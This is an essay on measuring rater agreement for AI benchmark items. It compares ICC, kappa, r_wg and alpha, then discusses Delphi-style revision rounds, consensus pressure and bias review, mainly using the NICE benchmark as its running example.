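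Researchers usually justify the 0.70 cutoff by borrowing from test theory, where they prefer score reliability above 0.70. But score reliability concerns consistency, so a cutoff that suits it has no obvious bearing on how close raters' scores should be. Burke and Dunlap's limit for the AD has the same problem, because they derived it from the same 0.70 and the same assumption about random answers.

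On a five-point scale, an *r<sub>wg</sub>* of 0.70 requires an SD across raters of 0.77 or less. The top panel in the table, whose raters have ordinary differences of opinion, is well below 0.70. In NICE, the published means and CVs imply an *r<sub>wg</sub>* of about 0.72 for the validity of a typical social perception item and 0.57 for a typical communication item.

Another version of the index gives higher values because it replaces the random reference level with the variance of a panel split evenly between the two ends of the scale, which is 4 on a five-point scale. The communication items would then get about 0.79, and nine 5s and one 1 would get 0.6 instead of 0.2. LeBreton and Senter proposed one set of labels for every version, so those ten ratings are labeled "moderate agreement" at 0.6 and "lack of agreement" at 0.2. O'Neill points out that this gives researchers little incentive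 to report a stricter version.

Pooling items can hide even more. A version of *r<sub>wg</sub>* for a set of *J* items rises with the number of items:

$$r_{wg(J)} = \frac{J\,\bar{r}}{J\,\bar{r} + (1 - \bar{r})}$$

where *r̄* is the average single-item value. If all 12 items in a dimension received nine 5s and one 1, each would have an *r<sub>wg</sub>* of 0.2, but together they would get 0.75 and pass the rule.

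### Agreement and consistency

The indices above need the scores for only one item. Other coefficients use a whole set of items, so they can measure consistency as well as agreement. Suppose one rater gives three items a 3, a 4 and a 5, while a stricter colleague gives them a 2, a 3 and a 4. The two raters never agree on a score, but they are consistent because they put the items in the same order, with the same distances between them.

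The intraclass correlation (ICC) is the share of the variance in the scores that comes from differences between the items. The consistency version excludes differences in the raters' general strictness and equals 1 for these two raters. The absolute-agreement version counts those differences as disagreement and equals 0.67.

Benchmark makers who want to rewrite their 20 weakest items need only consistency between raters, because a strict rater and a lenient one can still pick the same 20. A fixed threshold such as 3.5 requires agreement on the scores, because the strict rater would fail two of the three items and the lenient one only one.

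Researchers must also decide whether they want the ICC for one rater or for the panel's average. Erosheva, Martinková and Lee (2021), in *When zero may not be zero*, a study of how reviewers score grant proposals, give both formulas for the simplest model:

$$ICC_1 = \frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2 + \sigma^2} \qquad\qquad ICC_n = \frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2 + \sigma^2/n}$$

*τ*² is the variance of the items' true average scores, and *σ*² is the variance of different raters' scores for the same item. Averaging the scores of *n* raters divides *σ*² by *n*, so *ICC<sub>n</sub>* is higher than *ICC*<sub>1</sub> unless both are 0 or 1.

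The ICC for an average of even three raters can be much higher than the ICC for one rater. In *How well do large language models answer postoperative lumbar fusion questions?* (2026), the ICC for the quality of the models' answers was 0.52 for one rater and 0.77 for the average of three. The ICCs for relevance were 0.15 and 0.35. The higher figure is appropriate if benchmark makers use only the average rating, but it doesn't mean that any two raters agreed well.

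### Why good items produce poor coefficients

If a panel gives nearly every item a 4 or a 5, the items' true averages can't differ much, so *τ*² is small. The ICC then falls towards zero, even when raters score each item similarly. The published figures for social perception in NICE are an example.

Qi and colleagues report a mean validity rating of 4.4 for the 12 social perception items, with an SD of 0.35 and an average CV of 17%. The calculation below uses the 10 external raters and assumes that the SD is the spread of the items' average ratings, which seems likely.

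1. The CV implies an SD across raters of about 0.17 × 4.4, or 0.75. Its square, 0.56, is *σ*².
2. The variance of the items' observed averages is 0.35², or 0.1225.
3. Chance differences between raters account for about 0.56/10, or 0.056, of that variance. The remaining 0.0665 is *τ*².
4. *ICC*<sub>1</sub> is 0.0665/(0.0665 + 0.56), or about 0.1. *ICC*<sub>10</sub> is 0.0665/0.1225, or about 0.5.

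On the scale that Erosheva and colleagues cite, "fair" begins at 0.40 and "good" at 0.60, so the single-rater figure would count as "poor" and the panel's as "fair". The true values may be somewhat higher if some raters were generally stricter than others. Such strictness adds to the differences between raters but shifts every item's average equally, so step 3 would subtract too much.

An *ICC*<sub>10</sub> of 0.5 means that if a second panel of ten rated the same 12 items, its averages would probably correlate with the first panel's at about 0.5. The averages are therefore a weak guide to which social perception item is best. But the makers mainly had to decide whether each item was good enough, and most items with a mean near 4.4 are well above 3.5.

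In the other dimensions, a lower CV does not always come with a higher ICC. Self-consistency has the lowest average CV for validity, so its raters seem to have agreed most closely, but its estimated ICC is zero because chance alone could explain all the variation in its items' averages. Communication has one of the higher CVs but the highest ICC for a panel of ten, about 0.7, because its items differed more in quality and raters could tell them apart more consistently.

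Dropping weak items makes the problem worse. If the draft social perception items had included some bad ones, so that the true averages had an SD of 0.6, the same differences between raters would have given an *ICC*<sub>1</sub> of 0.39 and an *ICC*<sub>10</sub> of 0.87. Removing the bad items, as the makers should, would then have lowered both coefficients even though no rater had changed a score.

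Erosheva and colleagues show this with real reviews. Three reviewers scored each of 72 proposals to the American Institute of Biological Sciences (AIBS), and usually three scored each of 2,076 applications to the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). Across all submissions, *ICC*<sub>1</sub> was 0.37 for AIBS and 0.34 for NIH, and *ICC*<sub>3</sub> was 0.64 and 0.61, respectively. The estimates dropped to zero when the researchers kept only the best-rated proposals and these made up less than about 70% of the total.

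An earlier mock review of 25 funded proposals found an ICC of exactly zero, which other writers cited as a sign of "complete arbitrariness" in peer review. Erosheva and colleagues reject that interpretation and advise against calculating the ICC for a set that contains only proposals of similar quality. NICE likewise contains only items of similar quality. Its makers also used the ratings to select the items, as Erosheva and colleagues did with the proposals. Selecting on the ratings reduces both chance and real differences between the average ratings, which can make the estimated ICC lower than its true value.

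Mixing sources of different quality, by contrast, raises the ICC. In *Evaluating AI chatbots for providing health advice on occupational sedentary behavior* (2026), nine experts scored 60 responses, 20 from each of three sources. The single-rater ICC was 0.93 across all 60 but lower within each source. The experts could easily tell a good source from a bad one but had more trouble distinguishing responses from the same source.

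### What a coefficient near zero can mean

In *Assessing the Quality and Accuracy of ChatGPT-3.5 Responses to Patient Questions*, Heinz, Hakam and colleagues (2025) had two orthopaedic surgeons rate 20 answers about hip surgery. The average ratings for relevance, accuracy, clarity and completeness were between 4.85 and 5.00 out of 5. The surgeons gave identical scores for relevance every time and for completeness 70% of the time, but the ICCs were close to zero or impossible to calculate. The ICC for relevance could not be calculated because every score was a 5, so there was no variance.

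Heinz and colleagues conclude that the low values came from uniformly high ratings and not from a lack of consensus. They are right about the general level of the ratings. But the published mean, SD and rate of agreement for the completeness ratings imply that six answers got a 4 from one surgeon and a 5 from the other, and that no answer got a 4 from both. The surgeons agreed that the answers were nearly complete, but not on which ones had something missing, and the low ICC correctly reflects that disagreement.

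Such data can produce a negative estimate. *Systematic Scoring Differences in Large Language Model–Based Clinical Benchmarking Reveal Evaluator-Dependent Divergence* (2026) reports an ICC of −0.12 for one language model that two automated raters both scored near the maximum. According to the study, the negative value means that the raters showed no detectable consistency in telling cases apart, not that their agreement was worse than chance.

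Some researchers instead report the share of scores within one point of each other. In *Adaptation of the Motivational Interviewing Skills Code to Identify Client Language* (2025), raters of counselling sessions gave mostly 4s and 5s. Most of the ICCs for their overall ratings were below 0.40, but between 77% and 100% of the ratings were within one point. This statistic has the opposite weakness of overstating agreement when scores cluster, because raters who use only 4 and 5 are always within one point of each other.

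Careless raters would produce much the same pattern. If ten raters tossed a coin between 4 and 5 for every item, the average *r<sub>wg</sub>* would be about 0.88 and the true ICC would be zero. Careful raters scoring good items can also produce a high *r<sub>wg</sub>* and an ICC near zero, so neither figure shows whether the raters were careful. Benchmark makers could check by hiding some deliberately flawed items in the set. They could also publish the ICC for all the draft items, including the weak ones they later removed.

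### Kappa and its variants

Kappa is for ratings in categories, such as "keep" and "revise". Cohen designed it in 1960 because raters will sometimes choose the same category by chance (Banerjee et al., 1999, *Beyond kappa*).

$$\kappa = \frac{p_a - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here *p<sub>a</sub>* is the observed share of agreement and *p<sub>e</sub>* is the share expected by chance. Cohen calculated *p<sub>e</sub>* from how often each of two raters uses each category. Fleiss's version handles more raters and uses the panel's pooled frequencies. *Large-Sample Variance of Fleiss Generalized Kappa* (Gwet, 2020) notes that with two raters, Fleiss's version therefore reduces to an older coefficient, Scott's pi, rather than to Cohen's kappa. On a 1–5 scale, unweighted kappa counts ratings of 4 and 5 as the same amount of disagreement as ratings of 1 and 5. Weighted versions give partial credit for close scores.

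Kappa can be very low even when raters agree on nearly everything. Gwet proposed AC1 in 2008 to avoid this, and Brennan and Prediger had earlier suggested setting *p<sub>e</sub>* to 1 divided by the number of categories. The table shows all three coefficients for two raters who each approve or reject 100 items. In every row, they disagree about 10 items, and each rater rejects five of those.

| Both approve | Both reject | Exact agreement | Cohen's kappa | Brennan–Prediger | AC1 |
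|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 45 | 45 | 90% | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 85 | 5 | 90% | 0.44 | 0.80 | 0.88 |
| 90 | 0 | 90% | −0.05 | 0.80 | 0.89 |

The low kappa in the bottom row, which statisticians often call a paradox, reflects a real problem for a benchmark's makers. Each rater rejected five items, but none in common, so the panel does not help in deciding which items are bad. In the middle row, the raters agreed on five bad items. The Brennan–Prediger coefficient is nonetheless the same in both rows, and AC1 is slightly higher in the bottom one. Those two coefficients are better for showing that raters agree most items are acceptable, and Cohen's kappa is better for showing whether they detect the same faults.

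Klein (2018), in *Implementing a general framework for assessing interrater agreement in Stata*, suggests that kappa has stayed popular partly because statistical software offered few alternatives. Software has also led to mistakes about kappa's precision, because the statistics program SPSS and an R package had both included a widely used 1979 formula that is valid only for testing whether there is any agreement at all. In Gwet's simulation with seven raters and five categories, "95%" confidence intervals from this formula contained the true Fleiss kappa only 56–60% of the time, compared with 93–95% for Gwet's replacement formula.

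### Krippendorff's alpha

Krippendorff's alpha works with categories or numerical scores, any number of raters, and incomplete data:

$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

*D<sub>o</sub>* is the average disagreement between scores for the same item, and *D<sub>e</sub>* is the average disagreement between scores picked at random from the whole dataset. If nearly every score is a 4 or a 5, scores for different items are almost as close as scores for the same item, and alpha approaches zero. When scores are numerical and disagreement is measured as the squared difference, alpha is usually close to the single-rater ICC. Alpha would be about 0.1 for the validity of social perception in NICE, under the same assumption about the SD.

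A common rule treats 0.667 as the lowest alpha that supports tentative conclusions. *Response Quality of AI-Generated Answers to Orthodontic Patient Concerns* (2026) reported alphas below this threshold and ICCs between 0.55 and 0.65 for the average of three raters on empathy, comprehensiveness and patient-centredness. The paper explains that alpha describes individual raters, whereas its analysis used averages. This accounts for much of the gap, since a three-rater ICC of 0.60 corresponds to only 0.33 for one rater. The use of averages is a good reason to prefer the ICC for that analysis, but averaging doesn't make the individual ratings more consistent.

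### How far reviewers of benchmarks agreed

Bean and colleagues measured agreement in their review of 445 benchmarks. The 29 expert reviewers answered a fixed set of questions about each paper, and two of them independently answered 30 of the questions for a random sample of 46 papers. They agreed 68.1% of the time on average, with a mean Brennan–Prediger kappa of 0.52. The researchers preferred this version of kappa because many questions had one very common answer, and they describe the result as moderate consistency.

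Kappa varied widely around this average. It was 0.93 for whether a task could plausibly measure the benchmark's subject, but only 0.07 for whether the paper explicitly defined that subject. The finding that 78.2% of the benchmarks came with a definition is based on the second question. If two reviewers had each answered "yes" for a random 78% of papers, they would have agreed about 66% of the time. The actual reviewers agreed on only 54%, so Cohen's kappa would probably have been negative.

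Kappa was also low for judgments of whether a definition was contested (0.32) and whether the makers assessed their benchmark's validity (0.31). The review's percentages on these points are therefore rough, and other reviewers could have reached noticeably different ones.

For questions that allowed several answers, Bean and colleagues counted two reviewers as agreeing if more than 30% of the options ticked by either were ticked by both. For example, a reviewer who ticked one option would agree with another who ticked that option and two others. This rule makes some kappas higher than exact matching would, so 0.52 is a generous summary.

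### Choosing a statistic

The right statistic depends on whether the benchmark's makers want to check a single item, rank a set of items, or find out whether raters detect the same faults.

| Statistic | What it measures | Data needed | When it misleads |
|---|---|---|---|
| *r<sub>wg</sub>* | How much less raters differ on an item than random answers would | Every rater's score for one item | When raters give everything a high score, or when researchers pool many items |
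| Average deviation | The typical distance of a score from the mean, in points | Every rater's score for one item | When one rater strongly objects and the rest agree |
| *a<sub>wg</sub>* | How close disagreement comes to the maximum possible at the item's mean | Every rater's score for one item, from at least four raters on a five-point scale | When a single objection looks like a divided panel, or when the mean is very near the end of the scale |
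| ICC for one rater | The share of variance in individual scores that comes from differences between items | Several raters' scores for a set of items | When the items are similar in quality, or when the set mixes very good and very bad sources |
| ICC for the panel's average | How well the panel's averages distinguish between items | Several raters' scores for a set of items | When readers take it as agreement between individual raters, or when the items are similar in quality |
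| Krippendorff's alpha | How much less raters disagree about the same item than scores picked at random do | Scores or categories for a set of items, with gaps allowed | When nearly all the scores are the same |
| Cohen's or Fleiss's kappa | How much more often raters choose the same category than their overall frequencies would produce | Categories for a set of items, from two raters (Cohen) or more (Fleiss) | When readers take a low value to mean that raters rarely agreed, although nearly all items are in one category |
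| Brennan–Prediger or AC1 | Agreement beyond chance, with an allowance for chance that stays moderate or low when one category dominates | Categories for a set of items | When the makers want to know whether raters reject the same items |

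## Revision rounds and the pressure towards consensus

Published agreement figures usually describe a panel's final scores. By then the benchmark's makers have rewritten some items, and some raters have rescored them, often after learning what the others thought. Scores can rise because an item improved or because raters moved closer to the group, and no agreement index can separate the two effects.

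### The Delphi method

Most revision procedures borrow from the Delphi method, which RAND developed for collecting expert forecasts and estimates. Dalkey and Helmer (1963), in *An Experimental Application of the DELPHI Method to the Use of Experts*, gave its aim as obtaining the "most reliable opinion consensus" of a group of experts. Dalkey (1968), in *Experiments in Group Prediction*, listed three basic features. Experts answer anonymously, usually by questionnaire, so nobody has to contradict a senior colleague in public. They answer in several rounds, and between rounds the organisers show them a summary of the group's answers (controlled feedback). The organisers then summarise the group's opinion with a statistic such as the median.

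In RAND's experiments, answers usually varied widely in the first round and moved closer together in each later one. RAND could separately test whether they also became more accurate, because the experiments included questions with known answers. Dalkey (1969), in *The Delphi Method*, found that anonymous feedback made group estimates more accurate more often than not, while face-to-face discussion tended to make them less accurate. But Sackman, also at RAND, called the conventional method unreliable and scientifically unvalidated in his report *Delphi Assessment* (1974).

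Benchmark makers change the items between rating rounds, whereas classical Delphi panels often judge the same statement in every round, so only their opinions can change.

### What another round can repair

Suppose a rater gives the "I'm fine" item a 2 for reliability and comments that two of the three replies mean nearly the same thing. The writers replace one of them, and the rater now gives the item a 4. The higher score correctly reflects an improvement in the item.

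In an early RAND experiment, reported in *The Delphi Method, IV* (Dalkey, Brown and Cochran, 1970), people answered 20 general knowledge questions and then revised their answers after receiving feedback. More detailed statistics about the group's answers did not improve accuracy. Accuracy improved when the feedback included a relevant fact, and people also changed more answers. For a rating panel, the equivalent of a relevant fact is a comment such as "in this region, guests wait for the host to sit", which the other raters can check against what they know.

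Another round can also clear up differences in what raters think they are judging. Veugelers, Gaakeer and colleagues (2020), in *Improving design choices in Delphi studies in medicine*, asked 20 emergency physicians to agree on minimum standards for Dutch emergency departments. The physicians spent several rounds agreeing on definitions of the facilities and tests before voting on which ones a department needs. Benchmark makers could likewise have raters agree on definitions of the dimensions before anyone rates an item.

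### How raters respond to the group's opinion

*The COMET Handbook*, a guide to choosing what clinical trials should measure, presents feedback as the way to increase consensus. Feedback is useful when a group has to settle on a common list, but it becomes a problem when benchmark makers later cite the resulting consensus as evidence that an item is good.

In *Consensus in the Delphi method*, Barrios, Guilera and colleagues (2020) analysed five studies in which 628 mental health professionals judged whether aspects of human functioning, such as attention, were relevant to assessing or treating people with schizophrenia. The professionals then judged the same list again after seeing their own earlier answers and the percentage of the panel that had called each aspect relevant.

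Raters changed only 11.2% of their answers, but aspects with at least 75% support usually gained support in the next round, and those below 75% usually lost it. On aspects with at least 75% support, raters had disagreed with the majority in about 12% of their answers on average, and they switched nearly half of these to the majority's side. They changed only about 4% of the answers that already agreed with the majority.

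Random wavering accounts for some of this, because a rater who wavers is more likely to choose the popular answer the second time. But wavering alone would tend to pull high and low levels of support towards the middle, and here they moved apart. This suggests that the feedback had an effect, although the study had no comparison group that received none. The instruction to keep the list as short as was practical may also have contributed, by giving raters a reason to abandon aspects with weak support.

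Barrios and colleagues recommend 75% as the threshold for consensus because the pattern reverses at that level. This doesn't seem a good reason to trust agreement above 75%. If raters tend to join a majority of that size once they hear about it, agreement in a later round is partly an effect of telling them the earlier result.

It also matters whose opinions raters see. *Three nested randomized controlled trials of peer-only or multiple stakeholder group feedback* (Brookes, Macefield and colleagues, 2016) describes trials in which patients and health professionals rated the importance of items such as the outcomes of cancer surgery. Before the second round, half the participants saw only their own group's scores, while the other half saw both groups' scores, shown separately.

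| Study | Patients and professionals agreed on keeping or dropping an item, after seeing only their own group's scores | The same, after seeing both groups' scores |
|---|---|---|
| Colorectal cancer surgery | 65% | 74% |
| Breast reconstruction | 82% | 94% |
| Oesophageal cancer surgery | 65% | 78% |

The type of feedback made almost no difference to how many scores raters changed, but it did affect which items passed. Depending on the study and the group of raters, between 3% and 22% of the items passed with one type of feedback and failed with the other. The standard deviation across raters also fell further when they saw both groups' scores. In the oesophageal cancer study, it fell by 0.45 points on a nine-point scale, compared with 0.19 with the other type of feedback.

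Some of those reversals were probably chance, since several of the randomised groups had about 40 members or fewer. Raters also didn't always move towards the opinion they were shown. Professionals cared less than patients about passing blood as an outcome, and patients who learned this were less likely than other patients to call it essential (55% against 79%). But professionals cared more than patients about the number of lymph nodes removed, and patients who learned that were also less likely than other patients to call it essential (56% against 74%).

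In a similar trial on prostate cancer, *A randomised trial comparing three Delphi feedback strategies*, MacLennan, Kirkham and colleagues found no meaningful differences between types of feedback. Patients and professionals had agreed on at least 84% of the outcomes from the start, which left little room for feedback to have an effect. The researchers also asked people why they had changed their scores. Of the 110 who answered, 51% mentioned time to reflect and 33% mentioned other people's scores. People may therefore change their scores more often because they reconsider than because they conform, though they don't always notice or admit that they followed the group.

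Showing raters their earlier answers seems to anchor them. In *The effects of feeding back experts' own initial ratings in Delphi studies* (2018), experts who did not see their first ratings changed their minds more often than those who did, and appeared to move further towards the group. However, agreement rose by a similar amount in both conditions.

Experiments with false feedback give the clearest evidence of conformity, because following the group can't improve an answer when the group's opinion is invented. In *Investigating expert bias toward statistical group feedback in the Delphi Technique*, Tolon (2005) asked people with a background in mathematics to estimate the areas of irregular shapes, then gave them a deceptive figure for the group's answer, and most moved towards it. In *The statistical manipulation of Delphi statements*, manipulated feedback was highly successful at steering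 panels to a chosen value, and more so with additional rounds.

Small shifts in ratings can change a benchmark's agreement figures. If ten raters give an item six 5s, two 4s and two 2s, the mean is 4.2 and the CV is 29%. Suppose the two dissenters learn the average and each raise their score to 3. The mean rises to 4.4 and the CV falls to 19%, even though the item has not changed and their objection may still be valid.

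### Rules that nobody fixed beforehand

Researchers can also reach consensus by defining it after seeing the data. Schifano and Niederberger looked for this in their review of 287 Delphi studies from the health sciences. Only 36% clearly reported that the definition was set beforehand, 3% set it afterwards, and the remaining 61% didn't make the timing clear. Many of that 61% may have set it beforehand without saying so. But the review covered only studies that stated a definition, so the field as a whole is probably less careful than these figures suggest.

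The reason for stopping was unclear in 46% of the studies, while 30% stopped after a set number of rounds, 23% when they had reached consensus, and only 9% when the answers had become stable. (Some studies used more than one criterion.) Stopping at consensus is risky because agreement fluctuates and might have fallen back below the threshold in a later round.

Agreement can also rise because experts drop out. In the studies whose panels did not grow, the last round had on average 19% fewer experts than the first. Schifano and Niederberger cite a suspicion that people with minority opinions are the ones who drop out. MacLennan and colleagues found little sign of this in their trial, where the 13 people who left had given an average score of 6.0 and those who stayed 5.8. But similar averages don't rule out different opinions on particular items. Experts who stay may also start agreeing with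 the majority just to end the survey, which Schifano and Niederberger list as a way of answering without real thought.

### How NICE sent items back

In the third round, Qi and colleagues asked only the low scorers to re-score the revised items. This is reasonable because the person who noticed a fault is best placed to judge whether the new wording fixes it, and specialists have limited time.

The NICE rule is one-sided, however, because it gives raters who scored an item low a chance to raise their scores but doesn't ask those who scored it high to look again. *Systematic Use of Expert Opinions* (Helmer-Hirschberg, 1967) describes an early version of the Delphi method that invited everyone whose answer fell outside the middle half to defend or reconsider it, which included people at both extremes. Even if the returning raters under the NICE rule never saw the other scores, they could guess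 that the makers wanted to keep the item and that a low score was preventing this.

The paper's main text and appendix give different triggers for revision. The main text requires revision for "any sub-threshold score", a rule the makers seem to have applied to average scores. In the appendix, a first-round item needs revision if both internal raters score it below 3.5 on a criterion. If one rater gives an item a 3 for neutrality and the other gives it a 5, the average of 4 passes, but under the appendix's rule the raters and the item's writers have to discuss the disagreement.

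In these discussions, the writers can explain what they meant by an ambiguous sentence. A rater who has heard the explanation may raise the score even if the sentence stays the same, but test takers will have to interpret the sentence without the explanation.

Qi and colleagues had items re-evaluated "until they met the threshold", and they report that all the retained items met it. The rule guarantees this result, so it is weak evidence of the items' quality. According to the appendix, they also replaced some items that didn't meet the requirements, but they don't report how many.

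### Why low scores rise on their own

A rating reflects the rater's lasting opinion of the item and passing influences, such as tiredness or a misread word. The lowest scores are more likely than others to have been lowered by passing influences. These mostly don't recur when the same people rate the same item again, so their scores tend to rise. The highest scores tend to fall for the same reason. Statisticians call this regression to the mean.

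Suppose ten raters give an item five 4s, two 3s and three 2s for validity, an average of 3.2. Suppose also that if they rated the unchanged item again, their first and second scores would correlate at 0.6, with the same average and spread. The expected second scores would then be as follows.

| First score | Number of raters | Expected second score |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 5 | 3.7 |
| 3 | 2 | 3.1 |
| 2 | 3 | 2.5 |

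If all ten raters scored again, the rises and falls would cancel out and the average would stay at 3.2. If only the five who gave a 2 or a 3 scored again, and their new scores replaced the old ones, the expected average would rise to about 3.36, just over halfway to the 3.5 threshold, without any change to the item or any social pressure.

Replacing scores in this way also mixes judgements of two versions of the item. The five raters who gave a 4 approved the old wording and have not rated the new one. Qi and colleagues don't explain how they combined old and new scores, so the size of this effect in NICE is unknown.

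The ends of the rating scale may add to the drift, because a rater who gave an item a 1 can only repeat the score or raise it. Epstein (2025) analysed 70,514 repeated responses from three surveys and found that answers near one end of a scale tended to move away from it, by more than regression to the mean and random error could explain.

Replacing the whole panel removes the one-sided choice of raters but not all of the regression to the mean. On average, chance somewhat lowered the first scores of the items that failed, so they would score better with a second panel even without revision. To test whether a revision helped, the benchmark's developers could give the old wording to half of the new raters and the new wording to the other half.

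### Repeated attempts

With a panel of 20, an item that 70% of all qualified experts would approve has a 24% chance of meeting the 0.78 standard, which takes 16 approvals. The chance grows if the makers keep trying. For an item with a chance *p* of passing once, the chance of passing at least once in *k* independent attempts is

$$P = 1 - (1-p)^k$$

With *p* at 0.24 and three attempts, this gives 1 − 0.76³, or about 56%. An item that would probably fail a single attempt will now probably pass, even though it hasn't changed. After ten attempts the chance is 94%, and with unlimited attempts the item is certain to pass eventually.

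| Share of all qualified experts who would approve | Passes in one attempt | Passes within three attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1% | 2% |
| 60% | 5% | 15% |
| 70% | 24% | 56% |
| 80% | 63% | 95% |
| 90% | 96% | Over 99% |

Repeated attempts mainly help borderline items, including some that should pass. A single panel would wrongly reject the 80% item, which meets the standard, 37% of the time. Very poor items' chances of passing rise little in absolute terms. One compromise is to allow three attempts but require 17 approvals each time. The 70% item would then pass 29% of the time and the 80% item 80% of the time.

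These figures assume a new panel for every attempt. Raters who return to an item will partly repeat their first judgement, so chance has less influence than in the table. However, they also know the item's history and may feel pressure to approve it. A real revision also changes *p*, ideally upwards, but a second score from the same few raters can't show by how much.

### Safer rules and what they cost

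Having new raters score the revised items is the most direct remedy for the pressure towards consensus, but it requires the most ratings. If 30 items fail and each had three low scorers, returning each item to those three for scores on three criteria produces 270 ratings, while using ten new raters produces 900. New raters may also overlook a fault that only one person noticed in the first round. To guard against this, the makers can ask that person whether the revision has removed the fault, and leave the scoring to the new raters.

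A stopping rule should state how many rounds an item can go through and what happens if the panel still disagrees. Veugelers and colleagues counted 70% agreement among their emergency physicians as consensus, but any two panel members who gave similar reasons could reopen a settled question. If a question had no consensus after four rounds, and there were no suggested changes or major shifts in opinion, the researchers accepted that the panel disagreed. The study took eight rounds plus a confirmation round and reached consensus on 96% of the questions in its main part.

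To keep all 20 physicians to the end, the organisers sent up to four reminders per round and sometimes telephoned. Veugelers and colleagues also warn that with too many rounds, even participants who firmly disagree may tire and move towards the average. Schifano and Niederberger recommend no more than three rounds.

The main drawback of a fixed limit on revision rounds is that a benchmark may lose decent items by chance. Each of NICE's dimensions has only 12 to 16 items, so losing a few could leave a facet with too little coverage. Makers can prepare for this by writing more items than they need. They should also let a single rater reopen the question of whether an answer key is wrong.

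Publishing the first-round scores has almost no drawbacks, except that the benchmark will look less polished. As Barrios and colleagues point out, comparing rounds shows whether consensus existed from the start or appeared only after feedback. The comparison is most useful if the makers mark which items they revised between rounds, because better wording may explain a rise in agreement on revised items but not a similar rise on unrevised ones.

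The same table should include the number of dropped items. If the 137 items in NICE came from a draft of 200, the threshold filtered out many items, but if the draft had 140, either the writers were very good or almost every weak item passed on a later attempt. The makers know which happened and could report it in one sentence.

Finally, benchmark makers can record disagreement instead of trying to remove it. *Delphi Technique in Health Sciences* (Niederberger and Spranger, 2020) describes a variant called the Policy Delphi, which aims to find out how widely opinions differ. It would suit items about manners or morals, on which competent people may never agree. A note that three of ten raters would swap the middle and worst responses is more informative than a score that rose from 3.2 to 3.6 in the third round. Benchmark users could then calculate a model's result with and without the disputed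 items.

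## Rating neutrality, and testing for bias with response data

Neutrality received the highest ratings of the three criteria in NICE, averaging about 4.5 across the 11 dimensions, compared with 4.3 for both validity and reliability. Qi and colleagues defined neutrality so broadly that a rater could take off points for an insult, a custom that outsiders wouldn't know or a debatable answer key. The high average means the raters noticed few such problems. Finding out whether people from different groups would do equally well on the items requires responses from test takers rather than ratings.

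### Four problems under one name

| Problem | Example | Evidence that would help to settle it |
|---|---|---|
| Offensive content | An item about the high suicide rate among Native Americans | Reactions of people from the group |
| Knowledge that some groups lack | An item about the weights of objects, including a football, which girls are less likely to have handled | Answers from girls and boys of equal ability |
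| A contested value in the answer key | A ranking item that puts "take the job your parents dislike" last | Answers from people with different values who haven't seen the key |
| Political slant | An item on rent control whose best response gives only the arguments in favour | Separate ratings from people with different politics |

The suicide and football examples come from Hambleton and Rodgers (1995), in *Item Bias Review*, and the other two are invented. Hambleton and Rodgers also describe an item that asked pupils which object begins with the same sound as "hand". The key was "heart", but black pupils more often chose the car because they knew "hog" as slang for a car, so they lost the mark despite having mastered the skill. A rater who didn't know the slang would have found nothing wrong with the item.

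An item is harder to fix when people dispute its answer key. Pupils who miss the football item lack information that the writers could supply or avoid requiring. But someone who ranks "take the job" first may fully understand the situation and disagree with the writers about what children owe their parents.

Some of these problems are unavoidable in a benchmark like NICE. Its sociocultural dimension is meant to cover knowledge of ethnic and national cultures, so an item that depends on such knowledge is testing what it should. Its 16 moral items can hardly have answer keys that don't assume some values. Both dimensions averaged 4.5 for neutrality, presumably because the raters considered the knowledge necessary and the values widely shared, but a different panel might disagree.

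Hambleton and Rodgers report that some researchers think raters can judge an item's fairness but not detect bias. Raters can see from the text whether an item portrays a group positively, but they have to predict whether members of the group will get it wrong for reasons unrelated to what it tests. Hambleton and Rodgers suggest including both fairness and bias questions on the rating form. Some of their fairness questions, such as whether names and social roles are balanced, apply to the whole test rather than to single items.

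### How testing organisations review items

ETS, which makes the GRE admissions test, began voluntary fairness reviews in the 1960s and made them compulsory in 1980. Its *Guidelines for Developing Fair Tests and Communications* (2022) cover anything that will reach 50 or more people outside the organisation, including speeches and websites. ETS says all staff who write or review test questions receive extensive training in the review procedure.

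Since the guidelines define fairness as equal validity for different groups, reviewers look for barriers unrelated to the construct: unneeded knowledge or skills, material that arouses strong negative emotions, and physical obstacles. For example, an item in a multiplication test might ask for the number of metres in 1.8 kilometres. People who don't know the metric system may get it wrong even if they multiply well. If one group knows the system less well than others, the item is unfair as well as less valid. If no group is at a disadvantage, ETS considers the item fair but invalid. In a test of metric conversion, the same item would be fair and valid. Raters therefore need to know the construct to judge neutrality, as they do to rate fit.

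ETS describes the guidelines as flexible and advises reviewers to apply them more strictly to tests of skills than to tests of subject knowledge, because a reading passage can be about almost anything, whereas an examination for doctors may have to describe distressing symptoms. Reviewers should also be stricter when test takers are young or the results have serious consequences. An item about a car's average speed is acceptable even though some test takers will have been in accidents, but an item about the average number of children killed in cars each year is acceptable only if validity requires it and no good substitute exists.

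Reviewers can also be too strict. ETS gives the example of a reviewer who objects to a picture of a mother and child because it might upset orphans, and warns that excessive zeal can make a test less valid.

ETS holds that an item can be harder for one group without being biased. For example, students of mathematics outscore students of English on the quantitative part of the GRE because they know more mathematics. But if two ways of measuring something are equally valid and practical, ETS prefers the one with the smaller difference between groups.

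The guidelines apply as written to tests designed for the United States, and ETS expects them to need changes for other countries, since people in different places take offence at different things. Makers of a Chinese benchmark would have to write some of the rules themselves, but they could still borrow the idea of naming each barrier and asking about it separately, because a single neutrality score, like the single reliability score, doesn't show the writers what to fix.

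Critics object that removing sensitive material isn't neutral either. Every item in the school tests shared by a group of American states and territories must comply with Smarter Balanced's *Bias and Sensitivity Guidelines* (2021). Randall (2023), in *It Ain't Near 'Bout Fair*, points out that the guidelines list human pregnancy and painful experiments on people as topics to avoid. Pupils therefore never read about a pregnant woman running a meeting, and a science or history test can't mention the Tuskegee syphilis experiments, which helped bring about today's research ethics reviews. Randall thinks fear of complaints and lost contracts drives such rules. Hu and Meyer, in *Culturally Sustaining Content Development*, add that removing context from items can leave the dominant culture as the only one on the test.

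These are arguments about what a test should contain, and score data can't settle them. But they show a weakness in neutrality ratings, which is that raters tend to see an item as neutral when it matches their own idea of normal life.

### Comparing people of equal ability

To test for differential item functioning (DIF), analysts have to compare people of equal ability from different groups. They can't observe ability directly, so they usually match test takers on their total score.

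Suppose 180 people from each of two regions take a test of social skill. One item describes a dinner, and its answer key ranks "sit down before the host" as the worst response. Guests are expected to wait for the host to sit in region A but not in region B. An analyst could check the item for bias with the Mantel–Haenszel procedure.

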